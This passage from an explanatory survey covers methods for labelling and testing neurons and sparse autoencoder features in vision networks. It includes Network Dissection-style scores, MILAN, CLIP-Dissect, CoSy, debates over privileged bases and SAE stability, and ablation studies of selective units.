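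Many papers, including Gale and colleagues', swap these two names because they use the unit to predict the label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the definitions given here and illustrates them with a unit that responds to pets. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active only for the first three.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
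|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the correct label for a unit is "pet", the label "dog" has the same precision because every dog activates the unit, and "animal" has the same recall because every pet is an animal. Neither measure alone can identify the correct label. The IoU, which here counts images instead of pixels, is highest for "pet" because it falls when a label is too narrow or too broad.

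Channel 17 was activated by 300 of the 500 dog photographs and by 600 photographs in total. As a predictor of activation, the label "dog" therefore has a precision of 60%, a recall of 50% and an IoU of 300/800 = 0.375. Researchers also use the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared images divided by the sum of the two groups' sizes, or 600/1,100 = 0.55. F1 ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

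### Writing a description

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces MILAN, a method whose labels aren't limited to a list. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a unit most and masks everything except the regions where the unit is most active. A captioning model then describes what those regions have in common. To train the model, the researchers collected 60,000 descriptions from people, three for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks.

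A captioning model tends to prefer vague phrases, because they are rarely wrong. MILAN therefore scores each candidate description d for a set of regions E by

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

where p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit. The second term gives an advantage to descriptions that people rarely use. Suppose "water" has probabilities of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "splashes of water" has 0.04 and 0.0001. The first term alone favours "water". With λ = 0.2, the value the researchers used, "water" scores −1.70 and "splashes of water" scores −1.38, so MILAN picks the more specific phrase.

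To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues left one network out of the training data and compared the descriptions of its units with ones written by people, using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. People had seen only the top 15 images when they wrote their descriptions, so a high score means that MILAN describes those images somewhat as people do, not that the description fits the unit's other responses. Hernandez and colleagues present the comparison as a basic check, not as direct evidence that the method is reliable. Some descriptions were wrong even about the top images. MILAN left out the cupcakes when describing a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, and for another unit it described brass instruments as noodle dishes.

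*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without human-written descriptions. It starts with a collection of unlabelled images and a list of 20,000 common English words, and uses CLIP to measure how well each word matches each image. It then records the unit's average activation for each image and chooses the word that best matches the images that activate the unit strongly, with a penalty for words that match the top images of many units. Only the top 100 images affect the choice, so this method too largely ignores moderate activations.

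Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the output units of a ResNet-50, whose correct labels are known because each unit stands for one class. The method picked the right label from the 1,000 class names for 95% of the units. Accuracy depended heavily on the measure used to compare words with activations, and also on the images. It fell to 16% with cosine similarity, a simpler measure, and to 46% with photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in a hundred classes.

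Hidden units are harder to label because nobody trained them to match a word. When Oikarinen and Weng evaluated their method's descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units, 65.5% were a good match. They acknowledge that a single word can't describe a unit that does different things at different levels of activation. But the method is fast enough to label whole networks. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in less than four minutes, compared with almost an hour for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection.

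### Testing a label on generated images

To check a written description of a unit, we can collect new images that match it and see whether they activate the unit. But there may be no labelled collection of images for a description such as "splashes of water". *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses an image generator to create images from the description, and compares the unit's responses to them with its responses to a control set of ordinary photographs.

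Two scores compare a unit's activations for generated images with its activations for control photographs. The first is the AUC, which here is the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than a control photograph does. The second is the average activation for the generated images minus the average for the controls, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. If the averages are 3 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, this score is 4.

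Generated images might activate units in ways photographs don't, so Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on 50 output units in each of four networks. The correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had between 0.44 and 0.49. The generated images activated the units slightly more than photographs of the same class, but the responses mostly overlapped. This supports the test for ordinary objects in the output layer, though not necessarily for abstract patterns in hidden layers.

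They then labelled 50 hidden units in each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's labels had average AUCs between 0.78 and 0.95. Labels from INVERT, which chooses them by their AUC on labelled images, had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN's averaged only 0.44 to 0.65, close to chance, even though its descriptions resemble people's more closely than Network Dissection's do. This may be because descriptions of a unit's top images don't predict its responses to new images, or because some of MILAN's descriptions, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are difficult for a generator to draw. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. INVERT has an advantage here because it optimizes the same kind of score that the test uses. In a ResNet-18, all the methods generally did worse in lower layers, where units tend to respond to simple patterns that are hard to put into words.

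CoSy mainly tests precision, so a label can get an almost perfect score while leaving out half of what activates the unit. Suppose that 2% of the control photographs show cats or dogs, and consider the unit that responds to both. Generated dogs will activate it about as much as those photographs do, and more than the other 98%. The AUC for "dog" is then about 0.98 + 0.02/2 = 0.99, the same as for "pet".

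Researchers still use CoSy. *LINE* (2026), a newer labelling method, evaluates its labels with CoSy and also generates images of concepts in a similar way. If a unit responds unusually strongly to some quirk of generated images, that quirk could both lead LINE to a wrong label and make the label look right in the evaluation.

### Which scores notice a bad label?

To test 18 ways of scoring a label, Oikarinen and colleagues made correct labels worse. In one test, they unmarked a random half of the images marked as matching the label, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the other, they marked random extra images until the number of marked images had doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.

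The table shows the share of units for which each score fell, averaged over several vision and language networks. The last column comes from a separate experiment on units with known labels and shows how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad | Known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
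| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| CoSy's type of AUC | 52.8% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and a score that combines precision and recall over many thresholds all passed. Neither of CoSy's two types of score passed. Showing people the top-activating images and asking whether a label fits them didn't pass either, because it is a test of recall.

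Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active for exactly 10 of 10,000 images, all of which match its label. If we remove the label from five of them, the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. The type of AUC that CoSy uses compares the five images that still have the label with the other 9,995, only five of which activate the unit equally strongly, so it falls only to 0.99975. That change is too small to notice. This is a particular problem for SAE features, which are usually active for few images.

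Kopf and colleagues had reason to use scores that ignore missing labels, because their control photographs may include dogs that nobody has marked. A stricter score would penalise the label "dog" whenever the unit correctly responded to one of them. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on ordinary photographs, then combining the two. They also stress that a score needs to pass their tests, but that passing is not enough. IoU passes because it ranks a correct label above a worse one, but that doesn't make 0.04 a sensible cut-off.

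Measuring how well a label fits over a unit's whole range requires judgments about many more images than the 15 that activate it most. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) tries to make this affordable with human judges. It chooses images by importance sampling, which favours those that matter most for the score, and this reduces the labelling cost about 30-fold. It also uses a statistical method to combine several people's answers, which reduces the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

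### SAE features against human annotations

The automatic scores for SAE features mostly measure whether a feature's top images look alike, although these features are often presented as more meaningful than units. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared the features with labels that people had given to images. One set of images showed birds, labelled with 312 attributes such as belly colour, and the other showed everyday scenes, labelled with 80 kinds of object. The team trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2.

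For each attribute, they found the feature with the highest F1 score, counting a feature as active whenever it was above zero. They also combined up to three features to detect an attribute. Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies, and one feature is active for 60 of them and for no other birds. Its F1 score is 120/160 = 0.75. A second feature is active for 30 of the remaining 40, and for 10 birds without stripes. If we count the attribute as detected when either feature is active, the score rises to 180/200 = 0.9. The program adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that best matches the images not yet covered, and stops when the score no longer improves. Combinations matched the annotations better than single features for every type of SAE.

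With more features to choose from, some will match an attribute by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Size can still affect the result because most of their SAEs keep 32 features active per image. In an SAE with 128 features, each is active for a quarter of the images on average, which is too often to match a rare attribute, compared with less than 1% in an SAE with 4,096. The best size therefore depends partly on how common the annotated attributes are.

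A feature could also match an attribute only because the two usually occur together. To test this, the researchers used an image editor to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. They changed one attribute of a bird in 2,933 pairs and removed an object from a scene in 2,534. If the matched features respond to the attribute itself, they should turn on when it is added and off when it is removed. The score is the average change for added attributes minus the average change for removed ones. For example, if the features for the new attribute turn on in 40% of the bird pairs and those for the old one turn off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

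This test changes the image and observes the feature, so it can show what the feature responds to but not whether the network uses that feature. It also depends on clean edits. People checked every scene pair, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged as doubtful. In a blind check of the unflagged bird pairs, people rejected about 11%.

Both new measures fell sharply when the researchers replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations. The Monosemanticity Score hardly changed, which is a serious weakness if one uses its average to judge a whole SAE. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that its designers didn't intend it for this. The user study described earlier also found some agreement between the score and people when comparing individual features.

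For one type of SAE trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. In everyday scenes, three of the four types of SAE also responded less well to edits at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend SAEs of moderate size. Across all the SAEs, those that matched the bird annotations better also tended to respond better to edits. For the scenes, the two measures were almost unrelated when several features could share a label, and negatively related for single features. A good match on ordinary photographs is therefore not enough to predict how features respond when the labelled object disappears.

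One feature was the best match for the label "sports ball". The four photographs that activated it most were all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. The feature may respond to courts, rackets or players' clothes, which often appear with a ball in ordinary photographs.

The matched features also weren't entirely specific. Features matched to attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone still switched on or off in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% seems high for features that should have stayed the same. Some of these switches may come from imperfect edits, and others from features shared by several attributes.

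Classifiers trained directly on the same CLIP outputs matched the annotations much better than any SAE did. The outputs therefore contained information about the attributes, but the SAEs didn't separate it into features that fit the labels. The remaining features may represent something meaningful that nobody annotated. The annotations also contain errors. The features matched to "striped breast" picked out birds that had visible stripes but lacked the label, so the score counted correct responses as mistakes. The features matched to "orange upperparts" picked out birds that were orange underneath, so the label was wrong for the features.

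## Are single channels the right things to test?

Most of the tests so far start by choosing a channel. If the channel scores badly, the layer may have no clear features, or it may have clear features that each involve several channels, and the score can't show which. Some researchers think a layer's channels are special directions in activation space, so it makes sense to test them one by one. Others think most features lie along directions spread over many channels.

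### Why the original axes might be special

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes a simple case in which only weights connect two layers, with no ReLU between them. We could rotate the first layer's activations by any angle and build the opposite rotation into the weights, and the output would stay the same. Nothing in such a network makes the original axes better than the rotated ones.

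ReLU changes this because it acts on each channel separately. If two channels have the values (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the values by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating them back gives (1, −1). Applying ReLU in the rotated axes therefore gives a different result, and the next layer's weights generally can't correct for the difference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes of this kind a privileged basis, because the architecture encourages features to align with them. Even so, features often don't align with the axes.

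Klindt and colleagues suggest that channels that are often active alone should be easier to interpret. With three channels, there are eight possible combinations of positive and negative values. In three of them, only one channel is positive, so after ReLU only that channel can distinguish the images in the group. In the layer they studied, channels whose activity followed the average of the others did tend to have a lower Interpretability Index, a score based on how alike a unit's top images are.

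A more direct test is to change the directions along which the activation function acts and see whether the activations align with the new ones. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, did this with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it. The new functions acted along directions other than those of the neurons, such as 48 chosen directions in a layer of 24 neurons. Bird then swept a cone through activation space and measured the share of activations inside it. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions rather than the neurons' directions. Untrained networks showed no such clustering.

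Since only the activation function favoured these directions, this is good evidence that it causes the alignment. But the networks were tiny and were trained only to reconstruct handwritten digits or small photographs. Activations can also cluster around an axis that means nothing to people.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested whether the channels of a larger network are special in a way that people would recognise. Earlier research had found that random combinations of units were as interpretable as single units. If that were true, rotating a layer would change which concepts have detectors but not how many do.

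Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, replacing its 256 units with 256 weighted sums of them, all at right angles to each other. When they ran Network Dissection again, the number of concepts with at least one detector had fallen by 80%. The number fell less when they rotated the layer only part of the way.

The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it and produce exactly the same output. So two layers can be equally useful to a network but differ greatly in how well their units match labels.

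The result shows that not every direction is as interpretable as a channel, but it doesn't show that channels are the best directions. A random direction mixes all 256 units with positive and negative weights, so if each feature combined three or four channels, a random rotation would hide it as thoroughly as it would hide a single-channel feature.

### Do separately trained networks share axes?

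Another test needs no labels. If a layer's axes are arbitrary, two networks that start from different random weights could represent the same information along different axes, and their units wouldn't match. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) checks whether units match by showing both networks the same images, correlating every unit of one with every unit of the other, and looking for the pairing with the highest average correlation.

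One-to-one pairing doesn't work if the networks have different numbers of units, so soft matching lets a unit divide its match among several partners. The score is the largest possible value of

sum of Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ over all pairs,

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i of one network and unit j of the other, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight of that match. The weights for each unit add up to 1/N, where N is the number of units in its own network.

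Suppose network X has three units, and network Z has copies of those three plus three others that are uncorrelated with them. Each unit of X has a weight of 1/3 to distribute, but each unit of Z can receive only 1/6. Half of each X unit's weight therefore goes to its copy and half to an unrelated unit, and the score is 0.5. A simpler measure, which pairs each unit of X with its best partner, would give 1. It would also give any very wide layer a high score, because a wide layer usually contains a similar unit.

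Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated one of the two networks. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. If the axes were arbitrary, it would have stayed the same. This happened with two ResNet-20 networks with different random starts, with a ResNet-20 and a VGG16, and with networks trained on different sets of images. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that Khosla and colleagues have since found the same in other vision networks, in audio networks and in sensory cortex.

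Separately trained networks therefore share axes more than chance predicts, though far from perfectly. Being shared doesn't make the axes meaningful to people. Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units don't seem to stand for anything we can name, and two networks could share a polysemantic unit as easily as a clear one.

A network can also have preferred directions that aren't single units. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) summarises the responses of a whole layer or brain region with 20 components, each a sum of several units with no negative weights. It records whether the same component responds most strongly to both images in every pair, averages this over 50 runs, and compares the resulting tables for two systems. In simulations, rotating the data even modestly lowered the match, while a standard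 measure based on distances between images rated the rotated and original data as very similar. The match depends on the original axes because the rule against negative numbers applies along them, even though each component can combine many units.

### From similar layers to matching channels

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation for shared axes. They call two networks weakly aligned if each unit of one equals a weighted sum of the other's units plus a constant, and strongly aligned if every unit has a counterpart in the other network that differs only in scale. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if the task is hard enough, weak alignment at two neighbouring layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one.

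The proof relies on the kink in ReLU. As an image changes gradually, a channel's value may pass through zero. At that point its output begins to rise, which puts a kink in the activations of the next layer. Weighted sums can't remove or create kinks. So if the next layers of two networks are weakly aligned, their kinks must occur at the same images. The channels that caused them must therefore cross zero together, so they match.

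This applies only to channels that the network uses, meaning that their values cross zero on the task's images and they have nonzero weight in the next layer. If every network of this design needs at least m used channels to solve the task, and the layer has d channels, then at least m/d of the layer's channels must have counterparts. For example, if the task requires 192 used channels in a layer of 256, at least 75% must have counterparts.

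Another theorem shows that if two networks have no redundant units and their last layers are weakly aligned, then their earlier layers must be strongly aligned, except for weights that would almost never come up by chance.

These theorems make shared axes less surprising, but it isn't clear how far they apply to trained networks. Yamins and Nayebi haven't estimated m for any real network, and they leave open whether training tends to produce the exceptional weights. They also prove versions for networks that are only roughly similar, but those versions contain constants that nobody has calculated. Like soft matching, the theorems concern whether units match each other, not whether people can understand them.

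In transformers, the result holds for the units inside each block but not for the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. Researchers often train SAEs on this stream, as in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Finding that an SAE feature is clearer than a single coordinate of the residual stream is only weak evidence that it would be clearer than a channel that follows a ReLU.

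### Three features in two channels

A small example illustrates the case for directions. Suppose stripes add 10 to channel 1, leaves add 10 to channel 2, and wheels add 10 to both. The last three columns show the responses of three directions that combine the channels.

| Image shows | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 minus channel 2 | Average of both | Channel 2 minus channel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
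| Stripes | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | −10 |
| Wheels | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Leaves | 0 | 10 | −10 | 5 | 10 |

Someone who tests only the channels will find two polysemantic units and miss that each of the three directions responds most to one thing. The drawback is that a photograph with both stripes and leaves gives (10, 10), the same as a photograph of wheels.

### Learned directions against channels

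In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers use algorithms to look for them. Klindt and colleagues used K-means, which sorts the images' activations into K groups. It assigns each image's activations to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. Each final centre defines a direction.

In an early layer of their ResNet-50, which has 256 channels, the K-means directions had a higher average Index than the channels. They also scored higher than the directions from several other methods, including an SAE, which scored higher than the channels. The number of groups made little difference. When a program took the forced-choice test, it was more accurate with the K-means directions at every level of difficulty. The advantage was largest when the program compared images by colour and smaller when it compared them by label.

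They also added pairs of channels together. Most sums had a lower Index than the better channel of the pair, but a good fraction had a higher one, and the channels with the lowest scores could improve the most. So some features may involve only a few channels.

However, K-means has a built-in advantage here. Images near the same centre have similar values in all 256 channels, so they are likely to look alike, whereas the top images of a single channel need similar values in only one. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between K-means directions and channels in an untrained network, where it can't reflect anything the network has learned. Training still changed what the directions captured, since colour predicted their responses best before training and object labels did afterwards.

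In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin and colleagues report stronger evidence from three experiments, in which 481 people gave 16,835 answers. They took 80 units each from a ResNet-50 and a VGG16 and paired each unit with a learned direction. One group took a version of the forced-choice test with the units, and another took it with the learned directions.

The learned directions came from non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a layer's activations A by ZDᵀ, where neither Z nor D has negative entries. The columns of D are the directions, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each image. People did consistently better with these directions than with single units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Colin and colleagues also controlled for a semantic confound in the standard test, in which people might answer by recognizing the general kind of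 thing pictured without finding the visual pattern the images share.

This is good evidence that people recognise learned directions more easily, but it concerns only what the researchers call visual coherence in strongly activating images. It isn't direct evidence for SAEs. Colin and colleagues avoided them partly because an SAE can learn directions with negative values, which activations after ReLU never have, and partly because SAEs are less stable.

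### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical example, which turns the 768 activations for each patch of an image into 8,192 features. The encoder computes

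z = ReLU(W x + b),

where x is the activation, z is the list of features, and W and b are learned weights and constants. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

reconstruction error + λ × average of |z|.

The second term penalises large feature values and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly.

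In the two-channel example, the SAE could rebuild the wheels image (10, 10) from two features that copy the channels, each with a value of 10, or from one feature that points halfway between the channels, with a value of 14.1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the values add up to 20 in the first case and 14.1 in the second, so the penalty favours a separate feature for wheels.

Many SAEs replace the penalty with the Top-K rule, under which the encoder keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder computes the last three columns of the table and K is 1, it keeps the 10 in every row, and the decoder can rebuild all three images perfectly. But if K is 2, the two channels can rebuild every image without a feature for wheels. The researcher's choice of K helps determine which features the SAE learns.

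Training an SAE may also favor features that aren't basic units of the network's representation. Suppose a network represents every sparrow as "bird" plus "sparrow" and every eagle as "bird" plus "eagle". An SAE can use one active feature per bird instead of two by learning one complete direction for sparrows and another for eagles, but it then loses the general bird feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that methods of this kind unavoidably split hierarchies.

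A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE's features are the right things to test either. The aircraft SAE explained 99.78% of the variance in its activations, but such a figure can be misleading when one direction dominates the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a vision network in which a single direction accounts for 96.2% of the variance. An SAE left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but that is about a third of the 3.8% that lies outside that direction.

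### Same data, different features

If SAEs recovered a network's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) tested this on several vision networks by training SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. It paired the directions of two SAEs to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. For a Top-K SAE on DINOv2, the average was only about 0.5.

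They read this, as a first approximation, to mean that half of the features return and the other half are entirely new. But an average of 0.5 could also mean that every direction has moved by 60 degrees. The more detailed figures in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* lie between these extremes. Across three random starts, 29% of features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7, while the median feature's best match was 0.40. Among 6,144 random directions in a space with 768 axes, the best match is typically only about 0.14. Results also vary between networks, as they did in the comparison of six vision transformers.

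Features that change with the random start may still be real. If a network has 20,000 features and an SAE has room for 6,000, two SAEs could find different but equally real ones. But neither would then be a complete list of what the network represents.

Training on more data might help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) studied this in language models, where each activation belongs to a token, a short piece of text. They compared an SAE trained on 500 million tokens with SAEs trained on fewer. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a similarity above 0.7 to those of the same feature in the larger run.

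| Tokens | Shared features, Top-K type | Shared features, penalty type |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Training on 5 million tokens already gave reconstruction close to that of the full run. Researchers who stop training when reconstruction looks good may therefore stop long before the features settle.

These percentages may also be higher than independent runs would give. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same position in both lists of features, which would be unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. More data might not make the features agree, either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge if the training objective has only one best set of features and training finds it, but nobody has shown that real networks meet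 these conditions. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features in language models carry little information and lie in subspaces that do reappear between runs. If so, different SAEs may be learning different axes for the same small part of activation space.

Fel and colleagues try to make SAEs more stable with the Archetypal SAE, in which every decoder direction has to be a weighted average of real activations. For example, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the activations (10, 0) and (10, 10) give the direction (10, 7.5). No weighted average of these two could give (10, −10), so the SAE can't learn a direction that lies far from the data. This made the features about as stable as those of older methods. A relaxed version, which lets directions move slightly away from the averages, rebuilt the activations as well as ordinary SAEs did.

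Stability alone is easy to achieve. A method that always returned a given network's original channels would be perfectly stable, but that wouldn't make the channels the network's features. Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether the SAEs recovered the directions a classifier uses and whether they could separate artificial mixtures of concepts. The relaxed version did better on these tests too. The concepts in each mixture are known, so the second test has a correct answer, though the features of a real network may be less tidy.

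### Controls with random weights

We can also test how much of an SAE's success depends on training by leaving some or all of its weights random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs on language models with ones in which some weights keep their random starting values. In four comparisons, the best of the partly random SAEs explained 7% to 8% less variance than the trained ones, but worked about as well for changing the model's behaviour, with results from 0.5% worse to 2.3% better.

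The same paper compares trained SAEs on four layers of CLIP with completely random ones. Some trained features in two of the layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous, so the difference wasn't always sharp. Training does improve reconstruction in vision networks, according to *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), where trained SAEs rebuilt each layer better than SAEs with random decoder directions, and with fewer active features.

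Another control is to train the SAE properly, but on an untrained network. Units can score above chance even before the network is trained, so an SAE might also learn tidy features that come only from the pictures. For language models, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated interpretability scores do not separate trained networks from random ones.

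*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), a study of a particle physics network, adds a further control by shuffling each unit's values separately across the training examples. Each unit keeps the same range of values, but the relations between units are lost, so any features that depend on combinations of units should disappear. Standard measures of SAE quality didn't distinguish the real network's activations from the shuffled ones or from those of the untrained network.

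Most of this evidence comes from outside vision, but the gap that Klindt and colleagues found in their untrained network supports the same conclusion. Researchers should therefore run the same test on an untrained network and report the difference.

### Can both positions be partly right?

The choice of unit can change the result of nearly every test in this field. In the two-channel example, suppose there are equally many photographs of stripes, wheels and leaves, and we label channel 1 "wheels". Every photograph of wheels activates it, but only half of the photographs that activate it show wheels, so its IoU is 0.5. The average of both channels, with a threshold of 8, has an IoU of 1 for the same label. In a forced-choice test, people would see a confusing mixture of stripes and wheels for channel 1. A feature visualization of channel 1 might show either stripes or wheels.

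Testing single channels can also change how networks compare. Colin and colleagues used the Hoyer index to measure how few channels each learned direction involves, and found that directions in ResNet-50 were spread over more channels than those in VGG16. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when people saw learned directions, but this difference did not appear in tests of single channels. The large comparisons of 9 and 835 networks tested only single channels, so their rankings may partly reflect how closely each network's features follow its channels.

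The two positions are compatible because their evidence comes from different comparisons. Channels do better than random rotations in Network Dissection and soft matching, but worse than directions fitted to the data in the work of Klindt and colleagues and Colin and colleagues. Both results are consistent with features that each combine a few channels. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* describes a similar middle position for language models, whose original axes carry information that a rotation would destroy but match other systems less well than the best possible rotation does.

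How much people gain at each step is uncertain, because the studies of vision used different networks and measures. An experiment could settle this by showing people random directions, channels and learned directions from the same layer, in a trained and an untrained network. Until then, the sensible choice depends on the layer. After a ReLU, channels are a reasonable place to start, and they are the same for everyone who studies the network. In a transformer's residual stream, there is little reason to prefer the original coordinates, so researchers have to rely on learned directions and should check that training the SAE from different random weights produces the same ones.

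## Does the network use a feature as its label suggests?

A unit can track a concept perfectly and still have little or no effect on how the network classifies images. Its outgoing weights may be close to zero, as in the earlier example, or it may raise the scores of all classes by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. A second channel with the same responses may also have opposite weights, so the two cancel out. A good label from Network Dissection doesn't rule any of this out, since the score measures only how well a unit matches a concept, as Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) explain in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. To find out whether the network uses a unit, researchers have to change the unit and measure how the output changes.

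### Changing one unit

The most common intervention is ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with a fixed value, usually zero or the unit's average over many images. If the output gets worse, the network relied on the unit in some way. Steering raises the activation instead. It tests whether the unit alone can produce the effect its label suggests, such as a higher score for "dog" on a photograph of an empty street. Researchers can also edit the weights. Setting all of a channel's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as setting the channel itself to zero, but setting just one to zero shows whether the later unit it connects to depends on the channel.

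A researcher could test the invented channel 17 from earlier in a network that classifies 100 kinds of object, using 100 photographs of each kind. For comparison, the researcher could switch off 200 other channels of the same layer, one at a time, and average the results.

| Channel set to zero | Accuracy on dogs | Average of the other 99 classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
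| Channel 17 | 50% | 69.9% | 69.7% |
| Random channel (average of 200) | 79% | 69.9% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, which is easy to overlook, but accuracy on dogs falls by 30 points, compared with 1 point for a random channel. If none of the 200 random channels lowered accuracy on dogs by more than 6 points, the 30-point drop is very unlikely to be an effect that just any channel would have.

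This shows that the network uses channel 17 to recognise dogs, but not that it uses the channel as a dog detector. Suppose half of the dogs are shaggy and half short-haired, and accuracy falls from 80% to 22% for the shaggy dogs but only from 80% to 78% for the others. The network is then using the channel to detect shaggy fur. Comparing the drop in accuracy across different kinds of image tests the label, so it helps to write down beforehand where accuracy should fall and where it should not.

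*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes a similar comparison for SAE features. It divides the drop in the targeted feature's output by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the intervention affected its target about as much as it affected the others on average.

### The dispute over selective units

In 2018 researchers disagreed about whether units with clear preferences matter at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class. If μ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ′ its average for all the others, then

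selectivity = (μ − μ′)/(μ + μ′).

A unit whose activation averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and a unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's overall error increased.

Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than others. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. Selective units were no more important in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet either. The researchers also found that batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations,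 made units less selective, although it usually helps networks perform well. They concluded that methods that study highly selective units may be misleading.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. One unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

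These drops are too large to be luck alone, though luck could explain part of them, because the worst of 365 classes will always show some damage. Each class has 200 test images, and if removing a unit spoiled 1% of all answers at random, the worst-hit class would typically lose 3 or 4 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer at random and removed single directions of the rotated version, and the worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when single units were removed.

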